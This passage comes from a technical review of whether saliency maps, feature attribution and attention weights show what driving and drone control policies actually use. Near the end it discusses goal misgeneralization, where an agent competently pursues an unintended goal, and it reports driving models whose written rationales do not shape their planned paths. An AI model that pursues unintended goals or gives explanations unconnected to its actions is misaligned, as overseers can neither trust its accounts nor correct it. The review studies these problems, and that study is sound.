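The theorem holds for any architecture, so even a drone that met every condition would not show that liquid networks are special. The theorem concerns a causal model of the environment that an observer could recover from the agent's choices, whereas the proof by Vorbach and colleagues concerns the form of the network's own equations. An LSTM that was robust enough would have learned the environment's causal structure, and an LTC network might have learned very little of it if it was not robust.

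### Is it the architecture or the training?

Several members of the drone team had earlier found that architecture made little consistent difference to robustness in driving (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2022, *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*). They recorded about five hours of real driving in different seasons and at night. They then trained 21 networks on part of the summer and winter recordings. Nine were convolutional, and the other twelve divided the image into patches, as transformers do. The team tested the networks in closed loop in a simulator built from the collection. Each network steered at constant speed until it left the road, which counted as a crash, or covered a set distance.

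No network crashed in any of the 8,400 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in the training data. Every network crashed in some of its 600 runs in fall, in spring and at night. The convolutional networks averaged 172 crashes and the patch-based ones 169. Individual networks varied much more, from 88 to 239 crashes.

The perfect record in familiar seasons shows that careful training can prevent the usual failure in closed loop, at least for staying on a road without traffic. The failure persists in full driving, where *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes policies that score well in open loop but do not transfer to closed loop.

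Lechner and colleagues suggest that more diverse data would improve robustness more than a new architecture would. But all 21 networks learned from the same recordings, so the experiment didn't test the effect of diversity. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* and named network size as the strongest factor instead. The crash counts from 2022 had already suggested this. Eight designs came in a smaller and a larger version, and in six of them the larger version crashed less often. For example, the larger version of the gMLP design crashed in 31 of 200 runs at night, and the smaller in 123.

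These driving results don't refute the claim about liquid networks, because none of the 21 networks was liquid. The driving study varied the part of the network that processes images. The drone study kept the design of that part fixed and varied the recurrent part that follows. The choice of recurrent network could matter a lot even if the choice of image network matters little. The 2022 paper suggests continuous-time recurrent networks for future work.

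The finding about size makes the drone results more surprising, since liquid networks are usually tiny. Chahine and colleagues mention a 2020 driving study, also led by Lechner, in which fewer than two dozen liquid neurons behind convolutional layers steered a real car. They describe those tests as staying within the training distribution, so the tests don't show how well such a small network works in new surroundings.

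### From a simulated room to a real lawn

Some of the same researchers tested liquid networks on drones again in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2024). They built a realistic simulation of one indoor room from 430 phone pictures and added red and blue spheres. The drone had to fly to a sphere, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. They trained the networks only in the simulation, then tested them on a real drone with cardboard disks as targets.

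The table shows the percentage of correct maneuvers, out of 100 in the simulated room and 40 at each real site. The networks differ in how many images per second their training data contained.

| Network | Simulated room | Real room | Real lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, varying rate | 96 | 75 | 50 |
| Liquid, 3 per second | 79 | 55 | not tested |
| Liquid, 9 per second | 64 | 55 | not tested |
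| LSTM, 3 per second | 72 | 12.5 | 0 |

The fairest comparison is between the liquid network and the LSTM that were both trained on three images per second. They performed similarly in the simulated room, but in the real room the liquid network succeeded 22 times and the LSTM 5 times. The gap between 75% and 12.5% is larger, but it reflects more than the architecture because the varying rate was extra data augmentation that the LSTM did not receive.

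The LSTM also had about 25 times as many parameters as the liquid networks. It may therefore have fitted details of the simulated room that the real room lacked, though the driving results suggest that size helps. Testing an LSTM as small as the liquid networks would have shown whether the liquid equations themselves made the difference.

This task has a clearer causal feature than flying to a chair, because changing only the color should reverse the turn. If a policy's turns don't depend on color, its success rates for red and blue can't add up to more than 100%, because turning left more often helps with red targets but hurts with blue ones. In the real room, the best liquid network scored 80% on red and 70% on blue, so it used the color. On the lawn, it scored 40% and 60%, which a drone could match by always reaching the target and then turning right at random 60% of the time.

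A drone that guessed each turn would have about a 3% chance of passing five targets in a row. The liquid network did this in a separate outdoor demonstration, but a single success is weak evidence if we don't know how many attempts it took.

### A different kind of shift

Evidence from another group suggests that liquid networks have a more specific strength, which is tolerating less frequent input and commands. In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained drone policies to avoid obstacles using LiDAR instead of a camera, then changed how often a policy received input and issued commands. At the training rate of 30 times per second, a standard CfC network and an LSTM both completed all 20 simulated flights. At 5 times per second, the CfC network completed 10 and the LSTM completed none.

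The team also tested why. Their own network, a modified CfC, completed 12 of 20 flights at the slow rate when it received the true time between updates, while a version that always used the training interval completed only 5. Much of the advantage therefore came from using the actual elapsed time, which a CfC network includes as t in its formula and a standard LSTM does not. Zong and colleagues likewise suggest that adaptive timing may be the main reason for the robustness reported for liquid networks. This explanation doesn't require the network to have identified the causes of the expert's actions.

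Irregular timing might have contributed to the gap between the simulated and the real room, since an onboard computer doesn't always run at a fixed rate. It is a less likely explanation for the 2023 gap on the patio, because the LSTM did about as well as the CfC network in the training woods with the same drone and computer. An irregular rate alone should have hurt the LSTM there too.

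## Do saliency maps show what an image-based policy uses?

The drones' saliency maps highlighted the red chair, and Chahine and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks had learned what mattered. Researchers had often drawn similar conclusions about policies that play video games, and Atrey and colleagues checked how many of those conclusions anyone had tested.

A survey of 90 papers that cited common types of saliency map found 11 that used the maps to support claims about a policy's behavior, 46 claims in all. Every claim treated a bright region as the thing the policy was focusing on, and 40 also explained what the policy was doing. Only three claims had any further experimental support. For one, the researchers collected more maps, but for the other two they changed the game. For example, maps of a Ms. Pac-Man policy suggested that it had memorized its route, so the researchers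 put an extra pellet beside the route, and the policy went past without eating it.

The untested claims include the suggestion by Greydanus and colleagues that their Pong policy had memorized a winning sequence of moves. Other claims are too vague to test. One is that a policy noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could disprove this.

### Turning a bright patch into a testable claim

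Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for such claims:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the policy has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behavior}

For the drones, the claim would be that if the saliency map highlights the chair, the network has learned to locate the chair and the drone will therefore fly to it. Stated this way, the claim can be tested, and it sometimes failed for the LSTM, whose map highlighted the chair while the drone flew away.

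To test a claim of this kind, a tester has to change the scene without changing the concept that the claim is about. The paper distinguishes three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays | stays | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stays | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
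| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods that alter the image distort it, for example by blurring a region. The, often unrealistic, results include images that the game could never draw, so the policy's response to them may be a poor guide to how it plays. The team therefore used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a tester can set the position of every object before the game draws the screen.

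### Moving the bricks in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps of trained policies often highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the policy has learned to aim there.

If so, shifting the bricks sideways should shift the bright region with them. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the team moved the bricks left and more salient when the team moved them right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, so the team moved the ball and paddle left as well, but the original pattern still did not reappear.

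This result could mean that the policy responds to tunnels only in certain places, or that the map doesn't track what the policy responds to. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the team measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not where the policy sent the ball. In either case, a bright tunnel in one frame was not good evidence that the policy aims at tunnels in general.

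### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the policy used the score to track its place on a memorized route, which would be a shortcut.

The team changed the displayed score in four ways, by occasionally resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the reward, typically because the player died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. For one type of map, which masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but three of the four are significant in its own table.

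The saliency maps were partly successful here, although Atrey and colleagues present the result as a failure. The reward fell when the displayed score was wrong, so the policy did depend on the score, and a developer who investigated the bright patch would have found a real shortcut. But the maps did not show how the policy used the score or how much a wrong score would lower the reward.

The last case study examined whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player. In maps made by blurring, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. But when the team moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varied during play probably produced the original pattern.

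These experiments used one trained policy for each of two games. They show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Scrambling the network

A saliency map can also show little about the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that still looks the same can't explain what was learned.

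| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their effect on the output | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer | Map hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes |
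| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients and multiplies by the difference from a baseline image | Signs change, but the visible shape remains |

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which leaves the image's outline visible in the saliency map. In one example, a bird was still recognizable after the team had randomized many of the network's layers.

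A second test gave similar results. The team shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape no longer had any relation to its label. An edge detector, which is not trained, also produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps. A map that outlines cars and lane markings could therefore come from a method that mostly finds edges.

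*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did not include VisualBackProp, the method used to make the drones' maps, and nobody seems to have published a test since of whether VisualBackProp's maps change when a network's layers are scrambled. Scrambling the layers that VisualBackProp leaves out, including the drones' whole liquid network or LSTM, would not change the map of a given image. Scrambling the convolutional layers would change the map, but perhaps not by much, because random filters can also respond to edges.

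A method that fails the test can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. In its modified test, each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. VisualBackProp might pass a similar two-object test, since training also shapes the convolutional layers.

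### Finding a shortcut that nobody mentioned

Greydanus and colleagues found that saliency maps helped students spot a policy with a planted shortcut, but that shortcut was a visible patch that the maps highlighted. A developer checking a new policy usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

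The researchers added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to other images made the network choose that class more than 85% of the time. A sound network chose that class less than 10% of the time.

When the tag was in the image, the defective networks' maps usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. The sound networks did not rely on the tag, but their maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that a sound network was defective. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

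The team also compared maps of images without the tag, since a developer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at those. For three of the four methods, the similarity between maps from defective and sound networks was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale. The maps therefore differed, but the team concluded that they would not alert anyone. That seems right, because maps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and a developer usually has only one network to look at.

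In a further experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The team warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table shows median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound, no warning | Defective, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, warning |
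|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject the defective classifier. Saliency maps did make them more hesitant, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had a warning and saw scores for named concepts rejected it, and those scores require someone to name the suspicious concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

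The problem could be worse in driving, where a shortcut may not be in the image. Alpamayo-1.5's planned distance depended much more on the car's own recent motion than on its cameras, and a saliency map drawn over the camera image can't show that.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the scores from some widely used methods can be uninformative about how a network responds to a change. The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on a baseline:

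Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here Φ_j is the score of feature j, x is the input being explained, and X is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single black image. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a policy's only input is the brightness of a warning light, which is currently 5, and the baseline is 0. The score is then the braking force at 5 minus the braking force at 0.

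| Policy | Braking at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off early | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score correctly shows what would happen if the light were off, but not whether a slightly brighter light would change the braking. Two policies have a score of 0.5, but only one would brake harder if the light were slightly brighter. The policy that levels off and the policy that ignores the light behave identically near 5, yet they have different scores.

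The general theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear.
- The question is how the output responds as a feature varies within some range around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The network could behave in many different ways outside the range. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.
- The user judges from the scores alone, without other assumptions about the data or the training that would narrow down the possible networks.

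Under these conditions, no rule that uses the scores to decide which of two behaviors a network has can do better than a coin toss in the worst case. The rule's lowest chance of being right for any network with the first behavior, plus its lowest chance for any network with the second, is at most 1, and a coin toss gives exactly 1.

The theorem does not apply to VisualBackProp, blurring or attention maps, whose scores don't add up in this way. It doesn't cover plain gradients either, which the paper proves reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also describes only the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing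 on images. The image tests involved individual pixels in small pictures, though, which is very different from testing whether a policy uses a pedestrian.

The paper's alternative is to change the input and run the network repeatedly. If the output can change no faster than the input, a tester can check whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By the paper's formula, n random trials detect such a response with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and the paper's estimate for ten pixels is about 20,000. Erasing a whole pedestrian avoids this growth by treating thousands of pixels as one feature.

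*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (deciding between every pair of features) when features are strongly correlated. If one network relies more on traffic cones and an equally good one relies more on the warning sign, any single ranking of the two cues is wrong for one of the networks. PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ differed in this way. A map of one trained policy is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both learned from similar demonstrations.

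### Newer methods for control policies

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to make saliency maps for control policies easier to test in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which responds directly to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues. Throughout training, they add up the saliency within each labeled object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over the same 50 inputs. Any change must therefore come from the network's weights, not from edges or colors in the images. They also reproduce their main results with other saliency methods and compare the saliency profiles with the policy's behavior, for example after changing the colors of the bricks in Breakout.

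Beylier and colleagues applied this method to Atari games, versions of Pong with different rewards, and a simulated human body with vision and a sense of its own posture. The profiles revealed unintended strategies and excessive reliance on redundant senses, and they corresponded to measurable differences in behavior. Because a profile can include inputs other than the image, it could also reveal a driving policy's reliance on its speed reading. But they agree that a profile alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature, so they also test behavior.

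For robot arms, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, build the map itself from interventions. Their program blurs random sets of image patches and records how much the action changes. Patch i receives the score

S_i = Σ_k δ_k (1 − m_ik) / (N(1 − p))

where δ_k is the squared change in the action under mask k, m_ik is 0 if that mask blurs patch i and 1 if not, N is the number of masks, and p is the probability of leaving a patch clear. A second measure, the nuisance mass ratio, takes the patches that make up a chosen share of the total score and reports what fraction of them belong to the irrelevant background. The paper reports that this ratio predicts how well policies cope with unfamiliar situations, and that the maps are more faithful than those of existing methods.

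The score can be above zero for patches that don't affect the action, which distorts the ratio. Suppose an image has two patches, a cup and a wall, and the action changes by 1 whenever the cup is blurred but never depends on the wall. With p = 0.5, the cup scores 1 and the wall scores 0.5, because half of the masks that blur the wall also blur the cup. The ranking is correct, but the cup accounts for only two thirds of the total. If the chosen share is 80%, the wall has to be included to reach it, and the ratio is 0.5 even though the wall never affects the action. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for measuring how much one policy relies on the background. Subtracting the average change over all masks would remove the wall's score.

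The method also requires someone to decide what is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues reasonably count the robot's own arm as relevant, but a policy could still use the arm's position in the wrong way, as PlanT 2.0 did with its car's heading.

### Masking what the map highlights

Saliency maps can pass a masking test, as the shift test on PilotNet suggested. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses maps to look for weaknesses in driving policies. It finds recurring visual patterns in a network's internal activations and draws heatmaps of where the most important ones appear. A vision-language model uses the heatmaps, the policy's controls and uncertainty, and data about nearby vehicles to generate a possible explanation of what went wrong. A language model then turns this explanation into new simulated scenes for retraining.

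Retraining raised four policies' average success rates on five kinds of dangerous scene from 22–37% to 86–93%. A competing method that also uses language models reached 58–70%. These results suggest that the diagnoses were useful, but not that the heatmaps were accurate, because the vision-language model had so much other information.

The masking test is more direct. Do and colleagues took a sequence of 13 frames, masked the highlighted regions and ran the policy again. The steering moved clearly away from its original course, mainly in the early and middle frames. During a hard turn near the eighth frame, masking made little difference. As a control, the team masked the same number of patches, which they describe as equally sized, at random positions, and the steering hardly changed. The effect was therefore not simply a reaction to covering part of the image, a possibility that Kim and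 Canny's masking test had left open.

This is good evidence that the policy's steering depended on the highlighted regions in those frames. The paper goes further and concludes that its explanations "faithfully capture the causal factors" behind the policy's behavior. A single sequence can't support this conclusion, especially since the paper doesn't name the policy tested or report the average size of the effect.

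Random patches are also a weak control, because many may land on sky or empty road that no policy would need for steering. A stricter control would mask things a driver would look at but the map did not highlight, such as a lane marking or a parked car. If masking them changed the steering as much as masking the highlighted regions did, the map would have missed something the policy uses.

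## Do attention weights show which objects a driving policy uses?

A network uses attention weights to set how much information each token passes on, so they might seem more trustworthy than other saliency maps. Designers of driving policies often treat them as explanations. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) lists TransFuser and two similar policies whose designers display attention weights to show which tokens most influenced a decision. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) adds up the attention inside the boxes around objects and divides it by the boxes' area. A high value shows that attention falls on objects, but not that the planned path depends on them.

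### The dispute over language models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in networks that classify texts or answer questions. In their main design, an LSTM produces a hidden state for each word, and attention weights set how much each state contributes to the output.

They first ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on the effect of deleting each word. The average rank correlations ranged from about zero to 0.49. In a simpler network, where each state depended on a single word, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. An LSTM's state for one word also contains information about neighboring words, much as each token in a driving transformer contains information about other tokens after the first layer.

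Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference, even when a single word had received most of the attention. They also searched for very different weights that changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01, and often found them. For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Shuffling did change predictions a lot for patient records that indicated diabetes, probably because a few words determine the answer.

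Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, calling the correlation experiments "convincing" but objecting to the invented weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention, so weights invented for one text at a time may be ones that no trained network would produce. They therefore trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, though the attention differed less than in the original search. For movie reviews, the predictions differed by 0.014 on average and the attention by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

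They also gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
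| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But this test measures how useful the weights are to another network, not whether the LSTM's own output depended on the words with high weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, and they concede that alternative attention can produce the same predictions in some tasks. They write that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. Finding a shortcut requires a faithful explanation, and the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest about whether attention provides one.

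In a later study, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction received almost the same average attention weight whether the model used the word anyway (0.011) or avoided it (0.012).

### An expert that sees one vehicle

The best-known evidence that attention weights show which objects a driving policy uses comes from *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022). Like its successor PlanT 2.0, PlanT plans from a list of objects. It learned from a rule-based expert that brakes because of one vehicle at a time, so the team tested whether they could identify that vehicle from PlanT's attention weights.

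At each moment, the researchers ran PlanT without letting it drive and ranked the vehicles by the total attention each received across all layers and heads. The expert then drove while seeing only the top-ranked vehicle. It achieved 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. It achieved 82.8% when the ranking came from a convolutional planner, for which the researchers ranked vehicles by removing them one at a time. The two rankings came from different planners, so these results don't show that attention is better than removal.

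The result shows that PlanT's attention usually picks out a vehicle that the expert needs to see. PlanT drives about as well as the expert, so its plans probably depend on many of the same vehicles, but the test doesn't measure how PlanT's own plan changes. The test also barely penalizes false alarms, because if the top-ranked car is harmless, the expert finds no collision risk and drives on.

### Removing every object in turn

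Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with changes in the policy's own plan. They used PlanT 2.0 and more than 80,000 scenes from two CARLA towns. In each scene, they removed every object in turn and calculated its relevance:

R_o = max(Δv_o / 2.0 m/s, ADE_o / 1.5 m)

Δv_o is the change in planned speed after removing object o, and ADE_o is the average distance between the original and new planned paths. An object is relevant if R_o is greater than 1. If removing a slow car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 meters per second and moves the path by 0.3 meters, R_o is the larger of 2 and 0.2, which is 2.

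The two divisors are noise floors, based on how much PlanT 2.0's plan can change when the same objects are listed in a different order in its input. In 99% of the team's reordering tests, the planned speed changed by less than 2.0 meters per second, and in 99% the path moved by less than 1.5 meters.

The team combined the attention weights in three ways:

- "Last" averages the heads in the final layer.
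- "Sum" adds the weights from every head and layer, as Renz and colleagues did.
- "Rollout" multiplies the layers' averaged weights together to follow information through the network.

For each object, they added up the attention it received from the output tokens that determine the car's speed and path. They ranked the objects by this score and looked for a sharp drop by dividing each score by the next one down the list, stopping at the first ratio above a threshold β. They counted the last object before the drop, and all those ranked above it, as relevant according to attention.

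"Last" performed worst at every threshold. "Sum" found more of the relevant objects, while "Rollout" had fewer false alarms. The table shows the results for "Sum" at the thresholds with its best recall (β = 1.1) and best precision (β = 2.0). Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention identified, and precision is the share of identified objects that were relevant.

| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
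|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object identified | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects identified | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention is a correlational, not causal, measure of relevance. They suggest it tends to highlight the vehicle directly ahead because PlanT 2.0's expert sets its speed by that vehicle. In one intersection scene, attention highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving but missed a car crossing the planned path.

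### What the thresholds do to the figures

The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects may understate how well attention identifies them. Suppose four objects have attention scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.09. The ratio of the first two scores is 1.2, which exceeds β = 1.1, so the procedure stops after one object. If the scene has two relevant objects, recall can't exceed 50%. If this happened in every such scene, a recall of 48% would mean that the top-ranked object was relevant about 96% of the time. Checking whether the two relevant objects ranked first and second would test attention more fairly.

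With β = 2.0, the same procedure identifies two of the four objects, because the first ratio above 2 is 0.25 / 0.10. A higher threshold can therefore identify more objects in one scene and none in another.

The low precision is a more serious problem. Suppose the car ahead gets high attention in all of 1,000 scenes, but removing it would change the plan in only 280. Recall is then 100% and precision is 28%. These are close to the reported figures for straight single-lane roads, although the reported figures come from two different thresholds. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so one object can stand out even when none affects the plan. Ranking objects by attention may therefore be a reasonable way to find which one matters most, but it may not reliably show whether any of them matters.

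This also helps reconcile the results with PlanT's 96.8%, because the earlier test penalized missed vehicles much more than false alarms.

### When two cars are each reason enough to brake

Removing one object at a time can be a misleading test of relevance when a scene contains redundant causes. In one invented scene, two cars cross the road ahead at the same distance, and the policy slows to 2 meters per second if either is there, so removing only one doesn't change its speed. In another, two slow cars side by side block both lanes, and removing either one opens a lane.

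| Removed | Planned speed, crossing cars | Relevance | Planned speed, blocked lanes | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 m/s | – | 5 m/s | – |
| Car A | 2 m/s | 0 | 10 m/s | 2.5 |
| Car B | 2 m/s | 0 | 10 m/s | 2.5 |
| Both | 10 m/s | 4 | 10 m/s | 2.5 |

The test works for the blocked lanes, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a similar scene in which both cars counted as relevant. But the test labels neither crossing car as relevant, although together they cause all of the braking. If attention identifies both cars, they count as two false alarms. The recall figures also leave out this scene because they include only scenes with at least one relevant object.

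Shapley values would credit both crossing cars. Removing either car first doesn't change the speed, but then removing the other raises it by 8 meters per second. Averaged over the two removal orders, each car gets 4 meters per second, or a relevance of 2.

The noise floors can also hide real effects. A change of 2.0 meters per second is 7.2 km/h, and 1.5 meters is almost half the width of a typical lane. If a policy sensibly moves over by 1 meter to pass a cyclist, the cyclist would still count as irrelevant unless the planned speed changed enough.

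The two problems can combine in ordinary traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car at 6 meters per second, with another car just ahead of that one. If removing the nearer car raises the planned speed to only 7.5 meters per second, because the second car is still in the way, the nearer car's relevance is 0.75, and the test would treat attention to it as a mistake.

Correcting for redundant causes and small effects would count more objects as relevant. If attention still selected the same objects, precision would rise or stay the same, while recall could rise or fall. The reported precision of 18.5% to 52.0% is therefore probably too low, but the paper doesn't report tests that removed pairs of objects, so the size of the error is unknown. Redundancy is less likely to explain the recall of about 48%, because each of the two objects in those scenes had changed the plan when removed alone.

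A follow-up could remove objects in pairs and average each plan over many input orders. If the effects of order are roughly independent, averaging over 16 orders would reduce the noise to about a quarter and allow a lower floor.

### Attention to the sky

A region can also attract attention without providing much useful information. A token that collects a head's spare attention is called an attention sink, and *Discrete-WAM* interprets its driving policy's strong attention to the sky partly as an attention sink. The pattern appeared in layers from the first to the last.

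When the researchers masked the top third of the front image, attention shifted toward road boundaries, lane markings and vehicles, but the plan's accuracy hardly changed. The experiments that shuffled a language network's attention weights had a similar result.

The masking check makes it unlikely that the policy relies much on what the sky looks like. However, the paper also suggests that the sky tokens may store a summary of the whole scene. Masking the sky's pixels can't rule this out, because the sky tokens remain in the network and could still store the summary. Testing this requires blocking the other tokens' access to the sky tokens.

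### Changing attention inside vision-language-action models

Researchers can block such a connection by adding a large negative number to its attention score before the network converts the scores into weights, which makes the weight practically zero. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses this method, called attention knockout, to find which connections general vision-language-action models need to produce an action.

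*CausalDriveBench* (2026) applied attention masking to driving models in one scene, where the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers gave each model five different written rationales and tested all eight combinations of blocking or allowing access to the images, the car's past motion and the rationale. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path did not measurably differ between rationales in any combination. The paper concludes that the part of the model that produces the path never reads the rationale. One scene is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the result fits the earlier finding that Alpamayo's explanations often called for a stop when its planned path did not include one.

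Without a test of this kind, attention shares are hard to interpret. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that when the Omnidrive model plans a path, about 24% of its attention goes to background information supplied as text and only 4% to the image. The paper cites this as evidence that such models rely heavily on the text when planning. That may be true, but the sky example shows that a large share of attention can have little effect on the plan. The 4% that goes to the image might still have a large effect.

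In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) increased attention instead of blocking it. In 50 synthetic scenes with a vehicle ahead, they added up to 4 to Alpamayo-R1's attention scores for that vehicle's image tokens. Adding 4 multiplies a token's weight by about 55 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so a vehicle with 2% of the attention would end up with about 53%.

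At this strongest setting, applying the change to the last eight of 36 layers moved the planned path by an average of about 17 centimeters over 6.4 seconds. Applying it to all the layers moved the path by 67.6 centimeters. Alpamayo-R1 builds its path from random noise, and in three scenes a different random seed alone moved the path by an average of 3.23 meters. The team could detect the change's smaller effect only by using the same seed before and after each change.

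The experiment shows that attention to the vehicle can influence the path, but not how much the vehicle influences it under normal conditions. It also gives no reason to equate more attention with more caution, since the path tended to shift toward the vehicle's side when the vehicle stayed ahead of the car.

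## What can these tests reveal about goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when, under distribution shift, an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a drone that flies smoothly to a decoy chair has kept its skill but behaves as if it had another goal, whereas drifting away after losing the target is a failure of skill. Dependence on the wrong cue can be evidence of an unintended goal, but relying on a cue is not the same as pursuing a goal.

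### Wrong goal or lost skill

Most work on the subject uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and it still acts in a goal-directed way. Its path τ counts as goal-directed if

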